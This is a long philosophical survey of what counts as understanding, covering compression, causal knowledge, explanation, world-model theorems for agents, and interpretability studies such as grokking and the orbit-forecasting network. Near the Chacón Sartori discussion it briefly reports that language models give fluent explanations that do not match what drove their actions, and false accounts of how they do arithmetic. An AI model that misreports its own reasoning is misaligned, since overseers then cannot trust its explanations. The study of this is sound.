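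It is hard to tell how much of the simplicity comes from teaching. A needlessly complicated model tends to fit accidents in past data and so predicts new data worse, which gives even a solitary scientist a reason to prefer simple laws. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that both pressures favor simplicity. They say that understanding should stay less principled where the social pressure is weaker. They could look for evidence in skills that people rarely put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position, where understanding does seem less principled. But that could also be because these skills have no short principles to find.

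Since nobody can see a mental model directly, they list signs of one: concise explanations, accurate predictions, success on hard new cases, sensible answers to what-if questions, and errors that follow a pattern. The list overlaps with the four abilities that Thórisson and colleagues would test. Patterned errors are the least obvious sign and a doubtful one. In Skemp's example, a boy got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 because he was applying a rule for multiplication, so he would make the same kind of mistake every time. His errors are good evidence that he had a rule, but not that he understood division.

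### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets before they understood why the planets move as they do. Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, points out that Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear although he put the earth at the centre and had no theory of gravity. Isaac Newton's law of gravity improved such predictions and also helped astronomers explain errors in them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they used the law to work out where an unseen planet must be pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

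Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network could make the same step from forecasts to a law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded each as a sequence of positions at regular intervals, rounding every coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They then trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Storing the recorded coordinates would take about 255 billion bits, while the weights, at 32 bits each, hold about 3.5 billion, so the network can't have stored the positions one by one, as the table adder stores sums.

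The model predicted very well on systems it had never seen, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a forecast that the planet would stay where it was.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on new tasks and examined how it generalised. They built 100 small datasets in which the right answers depended in simple ways on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. A network that relied on these quantities should have given similar answers for systems in similar states. Instead, this network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

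They also tested whether the network could predict the force of gravity. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system and trained it to supply the rest, which it did badly. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The right formula is F ∝ m1m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. From five samples of the answers, the program got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which leaves out distance. The program was allowed to use sines and cosines, so their appearance shouldn't be read as a law inside the network. The important result is that the formula changed from sample to sample.

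As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, which shows that the method can find the law when the learner has captured it. The comparison is slightly unfair because the network had to infer the masses. An orbit hardly reveals the planet's own mass, since heavy and light planets follow almost the same path. The researchers allowed for this by supplying two true force values from each test system. The poor results for our own solar system are harder to explain this way, because the force there always points at the sun and the network had the positions of both bodies.

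The same team tested three language models from mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's orbit and the true force at 10 of 450 points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The law of gravity was certainly in the models' training text, so they failed to recognise a case of it. But the test used only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

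### Replies to the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places. They examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not compute a force that depends on distance. They trained new networks on plain numbers and varied how many past positions each could see.

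A network given only a planet's last two positions represented the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network given a hundred positions represented the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9, but captured the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better over long stretches, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. By the prediction criterion it would therefore understand planets better, although it represented the law that governs them less accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

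Their set-up nearly builds the force into the task. The next position is roughly the current position, plus the previous displacement, plus a correction proportional to the force, so a network given only two positions almost has to compute that correction. They also used one sun of fixed mass, so their networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. They speculate that a Newtonian network would work in situations far outside its training.

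Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the coordinates as symbols and added physical guidance during training. After brief further training on forces, they compared the direction of each predicted force with the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Their plain network scored 0.337. The best version, which received positions relative to the star and extra training on how each planet's state changes over time, scored 0.544, equivalent to an angle of about 57 degrees. This comparison rests on a single training run.

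They also measured how well predicted orbits conserved angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet orbits its star. Averaged over three training runs, one change to the network cut its position error by more than two thirds but made it about a third worse at conserving angular momentum. So a network can forecast more accurately while following the physics less closely. More data and bigger networks may not fix this. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five network designs on eight kinds of physical system and finds that scale and prior training help in some conditions but do not reliably produce robust performance in new ones.

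A defender of the prediction criterion can reasonably reply that forces are also facts to be predicted, and that Vafa's network failed to predict them. But she then has to specify how wide a range of predictions the criterion requires. Kepler's laws don't predict how cannonballs move, but it would be odd to conclude that he understood nothing about planets.

A defender of compression can reply more easily, provided she counts the length of the model. A program that applies Newton's law takes perhaps a few thousand bits, plus a few starting numbers for each orbit. The network takes billions of bits, so by this measure it compresses the orbits poorly, however well it predicts them.

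### Compression against regeneration

Compression and the deletion test agree about anything a system can work out instead of storing, such as the rule adder's answer to 38 + 47, but they disagree about what the system does store. If one part of a description follows from the rest, replacing that part with instructions for working it out shortens the description, unless the instructions are at least as long as the part. A fully compressed store therefore has almost no redundancy, and if the system loses a part, it generally cannot rebuild that part from the rest.

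Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You* noticed the problem. One wrote that he memorized as little as possible and derived the rest when he needed it, so his knowledge would soon become unrecoverable if someone removed pieces at random. Another illustrated the point with a symmetric table that has zeros along its diagonal. A chart of the distances between ten cities, for example, has 100 entries, but ten are zeros and the other 90 contain each distance twice, which leaves 45 numbers to know.

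Suppose Anna memorises all 100 entries without noticing any pattern. Ben also memorises all 100, but notices that each distance is the same in both directions. Clara notices this too and memorises only the 45 distances. If each then forgets the entry for Paris to Rome, Ben can recover it from the entry for Rome to Paris. Anna still remembers the Rome to Paris entry but doesn't know it would help, and Clara can't recover the distance because she memorised it only once. The deletion test ranks Ben first and compression ranks Clara first, although the two knew the same things about the chart before the deletion.

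A defender of compression can say that Ben only has a spare copy, and that learning a chart twice doesn't improve anyone's understanding of it. A strict deletion would remove the distance wherever it is stored, just as a proper deletion of Otto's address has to include his notebook, and Ben would then do no better than Clara.

A defender of the deletion test can answer that redundant knowledge is often more than copies of the same fact. Another commenter, who used to sort his school physics into axioms and theorems, noticed that the conservation of momentum follows from the law that every force has an equal and opposite force. With some pairs of facts, he couldn't tell which was more basic. A student who keeps both facts of such a pair, and the link between them, can rebuild either. An ideal compressor would keep one and derive the other, so it would lose both if it lost the one it had kept.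 One reader doubted that anybody could compress deep knowledge this far, because it consists largely of connections between ideas. But Clara kept the connection and still lost the distance, because she no longer had anything to connect it to.

Description length also does not measure speed. An adder that can count could drop its 425 bits of digit sums and count out each sum instead, which would make it shorter but much slower. One commenter never memorised his nine times table because he could work out 9 × 8 as 70 + 2, and he reported still being slightly slower with nines as an adult. People store both rules and results because they need answers quickly, and the redundancy also lets them reconstruct what they forget.

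A defender of compression can allow for this by measuring the shortest description a system has found instead of everything it stores. Ben and Clara then tie, since both have reduced the chart to 45 numbers and a rule, and Anna comes last. But a researcher can no longer apply the criterion by measuring how much a system stores. Ben and Anna have the same 100 entries in memory, and the simplest way to find out which of them has noticed the symmetry is to delete an entry from each memory and see who can restore it.

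## Explanation and knowledge of causes as criteria

When the needle of a barometer falls, a storm often follows. Someone who has noticed this can predict storms fairly well and keep a shorter record of the weather, so she does well by the criteria of prediction and compression. But she may not know why storms come. Low air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's fall, so pushing the needle down with her finger would not bring a storm. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, understanding consists in knowledge of causes, and without it she does not understand storms.

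### Seeing, doing and imagining

According to the philosopher James Woodward (2003), X causes Y, roughly, if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. An intervention sets X from outside and can affect Y only through X. Pushing a barometer's needle is an intervention on the needle, but a fall in air pressure that moves the needle is not, because the pressure also affects the weather by another route. Woodward also holds that a good explanation lets a person say what would have happened if things had been different.

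The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose the pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. Storms come on 120 of those days and on 40 of the other 800. A barometer's needle falls on 190 of the low-pressure days and, in error, on 40 of the others. The instrument's errors are unrelated to storms.

"How likely is a storm when the needle falls?" is a question about association. The needle falls on 230 days, and storms come on 114 of the 190 with low pressure and 2 of the other 40, so the answer is 116 out of 230, or about 50 per cent. "How likely is a storm if somebody pushes the needle down every morning?" is a question about intervention. Storms still come on 160 days out of 1,000, so the answer is 16 per cent. Somebody who had only watched the needle would have no reason to expect the two answers to differ.

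Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened. Yesterday the pressure was low and a storm came. Would it have come if the pressure had been high? Even perfect knowledge of the effects of interventions does not settle this. Suppose that 120 of 200 low-pressure days had storms, and that raising the pressure on all 200 would have left 10. Those 10 might all fall on days that were calm at low pressure, or all on days that had storms. The chance that yesterday's storm would have come anyway is therefore between zero and one in twelve. Narrowing that range requires knowing how storms form.

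These levels let the causal criterion distinguish degrees of understanding. The person who only watches the barometer needle can answer questions about association. Someone who knows that moving the needle doesn't change the weather can answer some questions about intervention, and a meteorologist can answer some counterfactual questions about yesterday's weather. But people can memorize answers at any level. A child who has heard that pushing the needle makes no difference can say so correctly without knowing what air pressure is.

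### Having an explanation and repeating one

Alison Hills, who holds that understanding is an ability, uses an example to distinguish it from knowing the reason for something. Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, both of them now know that eating meat is wrong, and both can give the reason. But according to Hills, only Mary understands why it is wrong.

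On Hills's account, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give that explanation in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, and find the right reasons when she has only the conclusion. She can also draw the conclusion in a similar case where the reasons and conclusion are slightly different. Mary can see that her reason applies to eggs from caged hens but may not apply to meat from animals that lived well and died without pain, while Eleanor can only repeat what Mary told her.

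Eleanor meets the criterion of internal reproduction in the sense of recall. Drawing the conclusion from the reasons is rederivation after a shallow deletion, since the person gives up the conclusion but keeps the reasons. Drawing a conclusion in a similar case demands something else, because the person never had that conclusion to lose. This is also the most important item on Hills's list. Paraphrasing is easy for anyone good with words, including language models, which sometimes give a correct definition and then fail to apply it.

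Hills leaves open how different the similar case has to be. The table adder can answer both 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, and nobody would count the second as a new case, but 100 + 1 is a new case. Other critics think the whole list is wrong for morality. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. A man who has been publicly humiliated may see at once what is wrong with humiliating someone else, even if he is bad at explaining things.

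Henk de Regt and Kareem Khalifa both hold that scientific understanding requires explanation, but they disagree about what else it requires. For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a collection of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt holds that this takes a skill that nobody acquires just by following rules.

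The rule adder does badly by this standard. It gets 85 for 47 + 38, but it cannot estimate in advance that the answer will be a little under 90. Most adults can, which is how they catch a slip on a calculator. De Regt's test therefore reveals a difference that scores on the sums would not show.

Khalifa holds that to understand why something is so is to know a correct explanation of it. A person understands it better if she knows more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, or if she knows them in a more scientific way, having compared them with plausible rivals. On this view Eleanor does understand, though not much. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa says the same of students who learn explanations by rote, and adds that they would understand more if they learned further causal and theoretical detail. The dispute with Hills is partly about where to draw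 a line on a scale that both accept. But Khalifa's account suggests that a teacher should tell Eleanor more, while Hills's suggests that the teacher should have her work out some cases.

### Lipton's cases

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people can understand why something is so without having an explanation. He distinguished an explanation from the benefits it brings, which are knowledge of causes, of what must be so, of what could have been so, and of how different things fit together. People sometimes get these benefits without an explanation.

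One of Lipton's examples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. This is a contradiction, so the rate of fall cannot depend on weight. Lipton held that anyone who follows the argument understands why this must be so, although the argument gives no direct reason for it.

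In another example, Baker is a much better boxer than Able but has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round. Able then knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Someone who knows about the agreement but not the punch is wrong about how the fight ended, but she still knows something important, that Able would have won anyway. In Pearl's terms, she can answer a counterfactual question about the fight.

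Khalifa accepts that all of Lipton's cases involve some understanding, but he replies that in each case some correct explanation would give all of that understanding and more. A person who knows about both the agreement and the punch understands the result better than one who knows only about the agreement. Galileo ruled out one rival explanation, that weight determines the rate of fall, but somebody who knew the true explanation could rule it out too. Khalifa concludes that we should judge other kinds of understanding by the standard of explanation.

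This is a reasonable position, but it gives up the claim that understanding requires an explanation. Khalifa also says his argument is not conclusive, since he has examined only Lipton's examples. Explanation is therefore a better criterion for ranking people who understand something than for excluding people who don't.

### Where there are no causes

Mathematics is a difficulty for the view that understanding is knowledge of causes. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining squares, but nothing causes this, and nobody can intervene on a number. Yet mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that only show that a theorem is true from proofs that also show why.

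A program could settle the domino question by trying every arrangement and finding that none works. This search would be a valid proof, but a reader who checked it would not learn why no arrangement works. Khalifa gives an extreme example from physics. Either a quantity called parity is conserved in strong nuclear interactions or unicorns exist. Unicorns do not exist, so parity is conserved. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but nobody learns from this argument why parity is conserved.

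The argument from the colours of the squares is different because it shows what the result depends on. A reader who has grasped it can say what would happen if the board had other dimensions or lost two black squares from the middle. These are like Woodward's what-if questions, but about mathematical rather than causal dependence. Finnur Dellsén holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on, and he counts both kinds of dependence.

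His proposal also fits the case of the adders. A person who sees why minutes carry at sixty has grasped what carrying depends on, and the rule adder has not. But some what-if questions in mathematics make little sense. We can easily ask about a different board, but it is hard to say what it would mean for 7 to be divisible by 3. For a theorem about a single number, there may be very little the criterion can test.

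### Skill without words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that we can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot say how. *Inferring and Explaining* treats his claim that such knowledge cannot be put into words as a deliberate exaggeration, and holds that people can describe most skills, though only vaguely and sometimes misleadingly. A chess player may "see" the right move and then give a reason that played no part in how she found it.

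Lipton gave skill as another example of understanding without explanation. A scientist may become so expert with a complicated machine that he knows what each adjustment will do, although he cannot put this knowledge into words. In the same essay, Lipton mentioned people who learn from an orrery, a moving model of the solar system, why planets sometimes seem to go backwards in the sky.

Khalifa answers with a simpler machine, an oscillator controlled by a switch. Dan knows that flipping the switch starts and stops the oscillator, but he has no words for the switch or the oscillator. Emily knows what Dan knows and can also put it into words. If being able to put it into words has value, Emily understands more than Dan. If it has none, Khalifa sees no reason to deny that Dan can explain the machine by flipping the switch for someone, much as a mute person might explain it in sign language.

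Woodward's account seems to sort these cases better than a criterion based on the ability to speak. Dan knows what happens to the oscillator if he intervenes on the switch, so he has simple causal knowledge, whatever he can say about it. Recognising a face involves no such knowledge, since a person can recognise her cousin without knowing which features make the difference. A criterion that requires explanation in one's own words would exclude Dan. It would also exclude every animal and infant before anyone had tested them.

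### The trap in the tube

Researchers can test an animal's knowledge of causes by changing the apparatus. In 1994 the primatologists Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave four capuchin monkeys a transparent horizontal tube with food inside and a stick for pushing it out. A hole in the middle of the tube led down to a trap, and the food lay on one side of the hole. To get the food, a monkey had to insert the stick at the end farther from it, because pushing from the nearer end sent the food into the trap.

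Only one of the four monkeys learned to choose the correct end reliably. The experimenters then turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and could not catch anything. Either end would now have worked, but she went on using the one farther from the food. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that she had learned a rule about distance and did not understand what the trap did.

Limongelli, Sarah Boysen and Visalberghi gave the task to five chimpanzees the following year, and two learned it. Both also succeeded when the experimenters moved the trap so that the rule about distance would have misled them. The team took this as a sign that chimpanzees could foresee what the stick would do to the food. But a chimpanzee could also have succeeded by always pushing the food away from the hole, without knowing why food falls into holes.

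The upside-down tube is weaker evidence against the capuchin's understanding than it looks. She lost nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so she had no reason to change a method that worked. Francisco Silva and his colleagues reported in 2005 that adult humans also avoid the trap when it is upside down, and presumably they know how holes work. A fairer test penalizes the old habit, as moving the trap did for the chimpanzees. Even then, several rules could explain one animal's success on one variation, and experimenters can rule them out only by adding more variations.

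### A theorem about agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove for an idealised case that any agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of an objective. It copes if its average result falls only slightly short of the best possible one, that is, if its regret is small.

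The idea behind the proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that a skipper earns 1 by sailing on a calm day, loses 4 by sailing in a storm, and gets nothing if he stays in harbour. He should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below one in five. Now suppose he learns that an outside power will prevent storms on a certain share of days and force the pressure low on the rest, but not which days are which. Low pressure brings a storm 60 per cent of the time. He should sail once storms are prevented on more than two thirds of days, because at two thirds the chance of a storm is 60 per cent of one third, or 20 per cent.

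An observer who knows the payoffs and sees him switch at two thirds can work out the 60 per cent without looking at the sky. Richens and Everitt show how to use other mixtures of changes to work out which factors affect which, and how strongly. If the agent is not quite perfect, the observer gets an approximate model that may lack weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with the right causal model has enough information to cope with the changes.

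The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant factor in its environment, including random mixtures of these changes. Its decision must not affect the environment, just as the skipper's decision does not affect the weather. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in some finely balanced ones a factor can change without affecting the average payoff. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what change has taken place. This strengthens the result, since coping with unannounced changes is harder and would need at least as much knowledge.

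Richens and Everitt mention a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. She cannot experiment on them to see what works. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model.

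That sense is thin. The proof is about what an observer could recover from the agent's decisions, and it leaves open how the agent makes them. An observer with the table adder's 10,000 answers could also recover the carrying rule, but the table adder does not use that rule. The best reply resembles Levesque's argument about the Summation Room. There are infinitely many mixtures of changes, so no table could list a decision for each. An agent that handles them all must therefore have some method of working out its decisions, although the theorem does not identify it.

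### Agents that act on their surroundings

Decisions usually affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that they don't, and replaces robustness to change with an ability to reach goals. The agent receives goals made up of several steps, such as going to one place and then to another, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The failure rate, δ, is the most the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as that agent would.

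To see how goals can reveal a model, suppose that a robot has a lever that works with probability P. Offer it a choice between two goals, getting the lever to work at most k times in n pulls and getting it to work more than k times, and make it show its choice by its first move. If k is small, it should choose the goal of more than k successes. If k is large, it should choose the other. The value of k at which it switches, divided by n, is an estimate of P. From choices of this kind, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the probability of every outcome of every action, with an error of at most

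√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most about 0.053 if it can handle goals of depth 201. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. A small error can be large compared with a tiny probability, so an agent may know almost nothing about such events.

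Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but it can know this without knowing how likely any action is to work. Similarly, someone can know which of two keys is more likely to open a door without knowing how often either one works.

Their proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed laws, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The recovered model is also not a full causal model, because it gives the consequences of the agent's own actions but need not identify the causal relations among other things, such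 as the pressure, the needle and the storm.

Neither theorem applies to the network that forecast planetary orbits well without capturing the force of gravity, because it learned to continue one kind of orbit and never had to reach a goal or cope with a change in the force. Whether today's language models meet the theorems' conditions is an empirical question, though nobody can test an agent on every possible change.

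### Fluent explanations and effective actions

Tests of understanding in people usually rely on explanation and successful action going together. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether this holds for language models, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. Both models are now several releases old.

He set them two technical tasks. In one, the model tried to make ten small programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. It received only three rough measurements from the processor, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. In the other task, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes. These measurements, such as the network's error and how sharply its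 weights were changing, showed directly whether training was going well. In each of ten rounds, the model received the measurements, gave a diagnosis, chose a change and received the result.

Chacón Sartori scored actions and explanations separately. An action succeeded if the result improved, and an explanation succeeded if the measurement the model had singled out changed as it had predicted. In the compiler task, 72 per cent of actions succeeded but only 41 per cent of explanations did. In the training task, 60 per cent of actions and 90 per cent of explanations succeeded. The gap between the two success rates shifted by 61 percentage points between the tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 91.

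For one program, the model's explanation was that its change would reduce failures to find data in fast memory. The program got faster, by at most 1.3 per cent, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so the improvement must have come from something else. In the training task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made learning unstable. It then limited the size of each adjustment, but the network's error on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17. The explanations were all equally fluent, and a reader could not have told the good ones from the bad by their wording.

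The reversal between the tasks is interesting, but the comparison has several weaknesses and the exact figures deserve little trust. A measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason, and a correct explanation can fail the test if its effect is too small to measure. Chacón Sartori estimates that the explanation scores could be off by 10 to 15 points. The tasks also differ in more than how much the model can see. The training task offers twice as many choices, and people have been writing advice about the compiler task for longer, so a model may have read more of it. In a further experiment, he varied how many past rounds the model could consult, and the average success rate of its actions in the compiler task was between 20 and 33 per cent. He does not reconcile this with the 72 per cent.

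A low score for explanations in the compiler task may mainly reflect how little the task reveals about causes. An engineer who saw only three rough measurements might choose a sensible setting from experience and guess wrongly why it helped. People also invent reasons for their own choices, and language models have given false accounts of how they do arithmetic.

Chacón Sartori draws a stronger conclusion. He proposes that a system understands only if its explanations are consistent, match the facts, and are the basis for its actions. Philosophers call this last connection the basing relation. If a student has heard the right reason but guesses the right answer, the answer isn't based on that reason. He thinks both tasks show that language models lack this connection.

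The compiler task supports him to some extent, since a wrong explanation can hardly have made the action succeed. The training task is much less clear. Limiting the size of each adjustment is an obvious remedy for unstable learning, so the model may well have chosen it because of its diagnosis. Counting successes cannot show whether an action was based on an explanation, because an action with a good basis can fail and one without can succeed. A doctor can choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis, for example, and the patient may still die. Woodward's account suggests intervening on the explanation as a more direct test. If an experimenter replaced the model's diagnosis with a different one and the model still chose the same remedy, the diagnosis would have made no difference to its choice.

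## Looking inside the system for a model of the subject

Scoring a language model's actions and explanations from outside left it unclear whether the model had acted for the reason it gave. On one view, such uncertainty is normal because understanding depends on how a system produces its answers. Two systems that answer every question alike can then differ in understanding, as Block's machine would differ from the person whose conversation it matched. Telling them apart requires looking for an internal model, a structure that mirrors relations in the subject and that the system uses to produce its answers.

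Researchers can look inside a neural network in a way that nobody can with a pupil. They can record all of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see what happens to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out a network's procedures this way.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn proposes four conditions that such a search should look for. On his account, a system understands some property of a target, such as the shape of an orbit, to the extent that it meets them. Part of the system must work as an adequate model of the target. The model must track the property without memorising it. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, must connect parts of the model with parts of the target. The system must be able to derive the property from the model, at least approximately.

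The table adder fails the condition against memorising, which Freeborn suggests checking in two ways. A system that tracks a real regularity should still give right answers when something irrelevant changes, such as the lighting in a photograph. Its description should also not grow in proportion to the number of examples it has seen, as a table's does.

The condition about links keeps the account from being trivial. If an observer could choose the links afterwards, almost anything would contain a model of almost anything, much as Searle said we could interpret the molecules in a wall as a word processor. Freeborn therefore counts a link as part of the system only if it is fixed before use, works automatically, and contributes to what the system can do.

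One of Freeborn's four test cases is a ring. He trained a small network to predict F = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.49 from the coordinates of a point, using 262,144 points from a box around the ring. F is zero on the surface of a ring-shaped tube, negative inside it and positive outside. The training examples included no description of a ring or a hole. Freeborn collected the points at which the network's output was zero. They formed a single closed surface with one hole, although this kind of network can only build surfaces out of flat pieces. He concludes that the network understands, in a structural sense, that the surface has one hole.

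Finding the hole does not distinguish the network from a table of the 262,144 training values, because the same procedure would find a ring with one hole in those values themselves. The network differs from the table in having only 4,481 weights. It is also unclear whether the network derives anything about holes, since it only outputs values of F, and a separate program extracts the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn includes that program in the system, but in a note he calls its surface-extracting step a tool of the human investigator. By his own rule, an investigator's analysis can show that a network contains some information but not that the network derives it.

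Freeborn expects most understanding in neural networks to be "fractured", meaning that a network's competence consists of many locally reliable pieces. A small change to an input can move it to a piece that treats it quite differently, and the network's internal variables seldom match the ones a scientist would choose. He thinks fracturing is common because training rewards low error, and once a patchwork achieves that, there is little pressure to reorganise it into a few general principles. He adds that much human understanding, such as knowing how to catch a ball, is also piecemeal. His own four cases are mostly successes, so the support for fracturing comes largely from other people's studies.

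### Three tiers

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) grade understanding by the kind of structure that researchers find inside a system. They later described compression as the shadow of a mental model.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. A network has it when one internal feature, a pattern in its activations, represents a thing however the input presents it. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in many languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This last result matters most because it shows that the feature affects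 what the model writes.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts (for example, that the bridge is in San Francisco) and can include tracking a changing situation. Principled understanding, the highest tier, requires a circuit, which is a part of the network that applies one general procedure to a whole class of cases.

These tiers describe mechanisms rather than whole models. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model is a "motley mix" in which general circuits run alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts, and that any of them may determine a given answer. For example, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as that all apples are "vegetations". Other mechanisms responded to the content and outweighed the circuit. So finding a general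 circuit in a model does not show that the model relies on it to answer a particular question.

### From a memorised table to turning circles

Small networks that learn arithmetic provide the clearest evidence that different processes can produce the same answers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of a table, similar to the table adder's, and tested them on the rest. The arithmetic was modular, so numbers wrapped round like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

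In their most striking example, division with 97 numbers, the network was trained on half the table. Within 1,000 steps it answered the questions in that half almost perfectly, but for a long time it did no better than chance on the rest. It took nearly a million steps to answer them equally well. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking. It did not happen with the formula x³ + xy² + y, where networks trained on as much as 95 per cent of the table only memorised the answers they had been given.

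Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers that wrap round at 113, and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network treats each number as a position on a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn. To add 55 and 71 it turns 55 steps and then 71 more, which takes it once round and 13 steps further, so the answer is 13. It does the turning with multiplication, using identities such as

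cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by turning back that many steps and taking the cosine of the angle that remains. If the right answer is 13, it scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network solves this by using five circles, on which adding 1 means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps. An answer that is slightly off on one circle is then far off on others. If all five circles counted equally, 13 would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

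Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles made the network much less accurate. Removing every component of its output that did not belong to the circles reduced its error.

They then looked back at how the network had developed. It had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them. For the next 8,000 passes its answers hardly changed, and it still got the training pairs right and most of the unseen pairs wrong. But removing the circles did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, which showed that the network was coming to depend on the circles. This change could not be seen from the answers alone. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes the network shed what it had memorised and began to get the unseen pairs right.

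Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, pushed the network to drop its memorised answers, because the circles solve the problem with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that differ in efficiency. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

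Freeborn says that a network without weight decay would go on memorising indefinitely, and cites Power and colleagues. But they used no weight decay in their million-step example. Nanda's networks did need weight decay or some other restraint on complexity, so it is safer to conclude that pressure towards simplicity helps a great deal but isn't always necessary.

Adding by turning circles is unusual, but it works for every case, so it counts as addition by Levesque's standard. The network also produces nearly 9,000 sums that it never saw, so it cannot be recalling them. Its understanding is narrow, however, because it can add only numbers that wrap round at 113, and nothing in it connects them with quantities. The method of study is limited too. Researchers could recognise the circuit in earlier versions of the network only after deciphering the finished one. Nanda and colleagues could not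 predict when the jump would come, and their measures fit only this kind of task.

### A board inside the network

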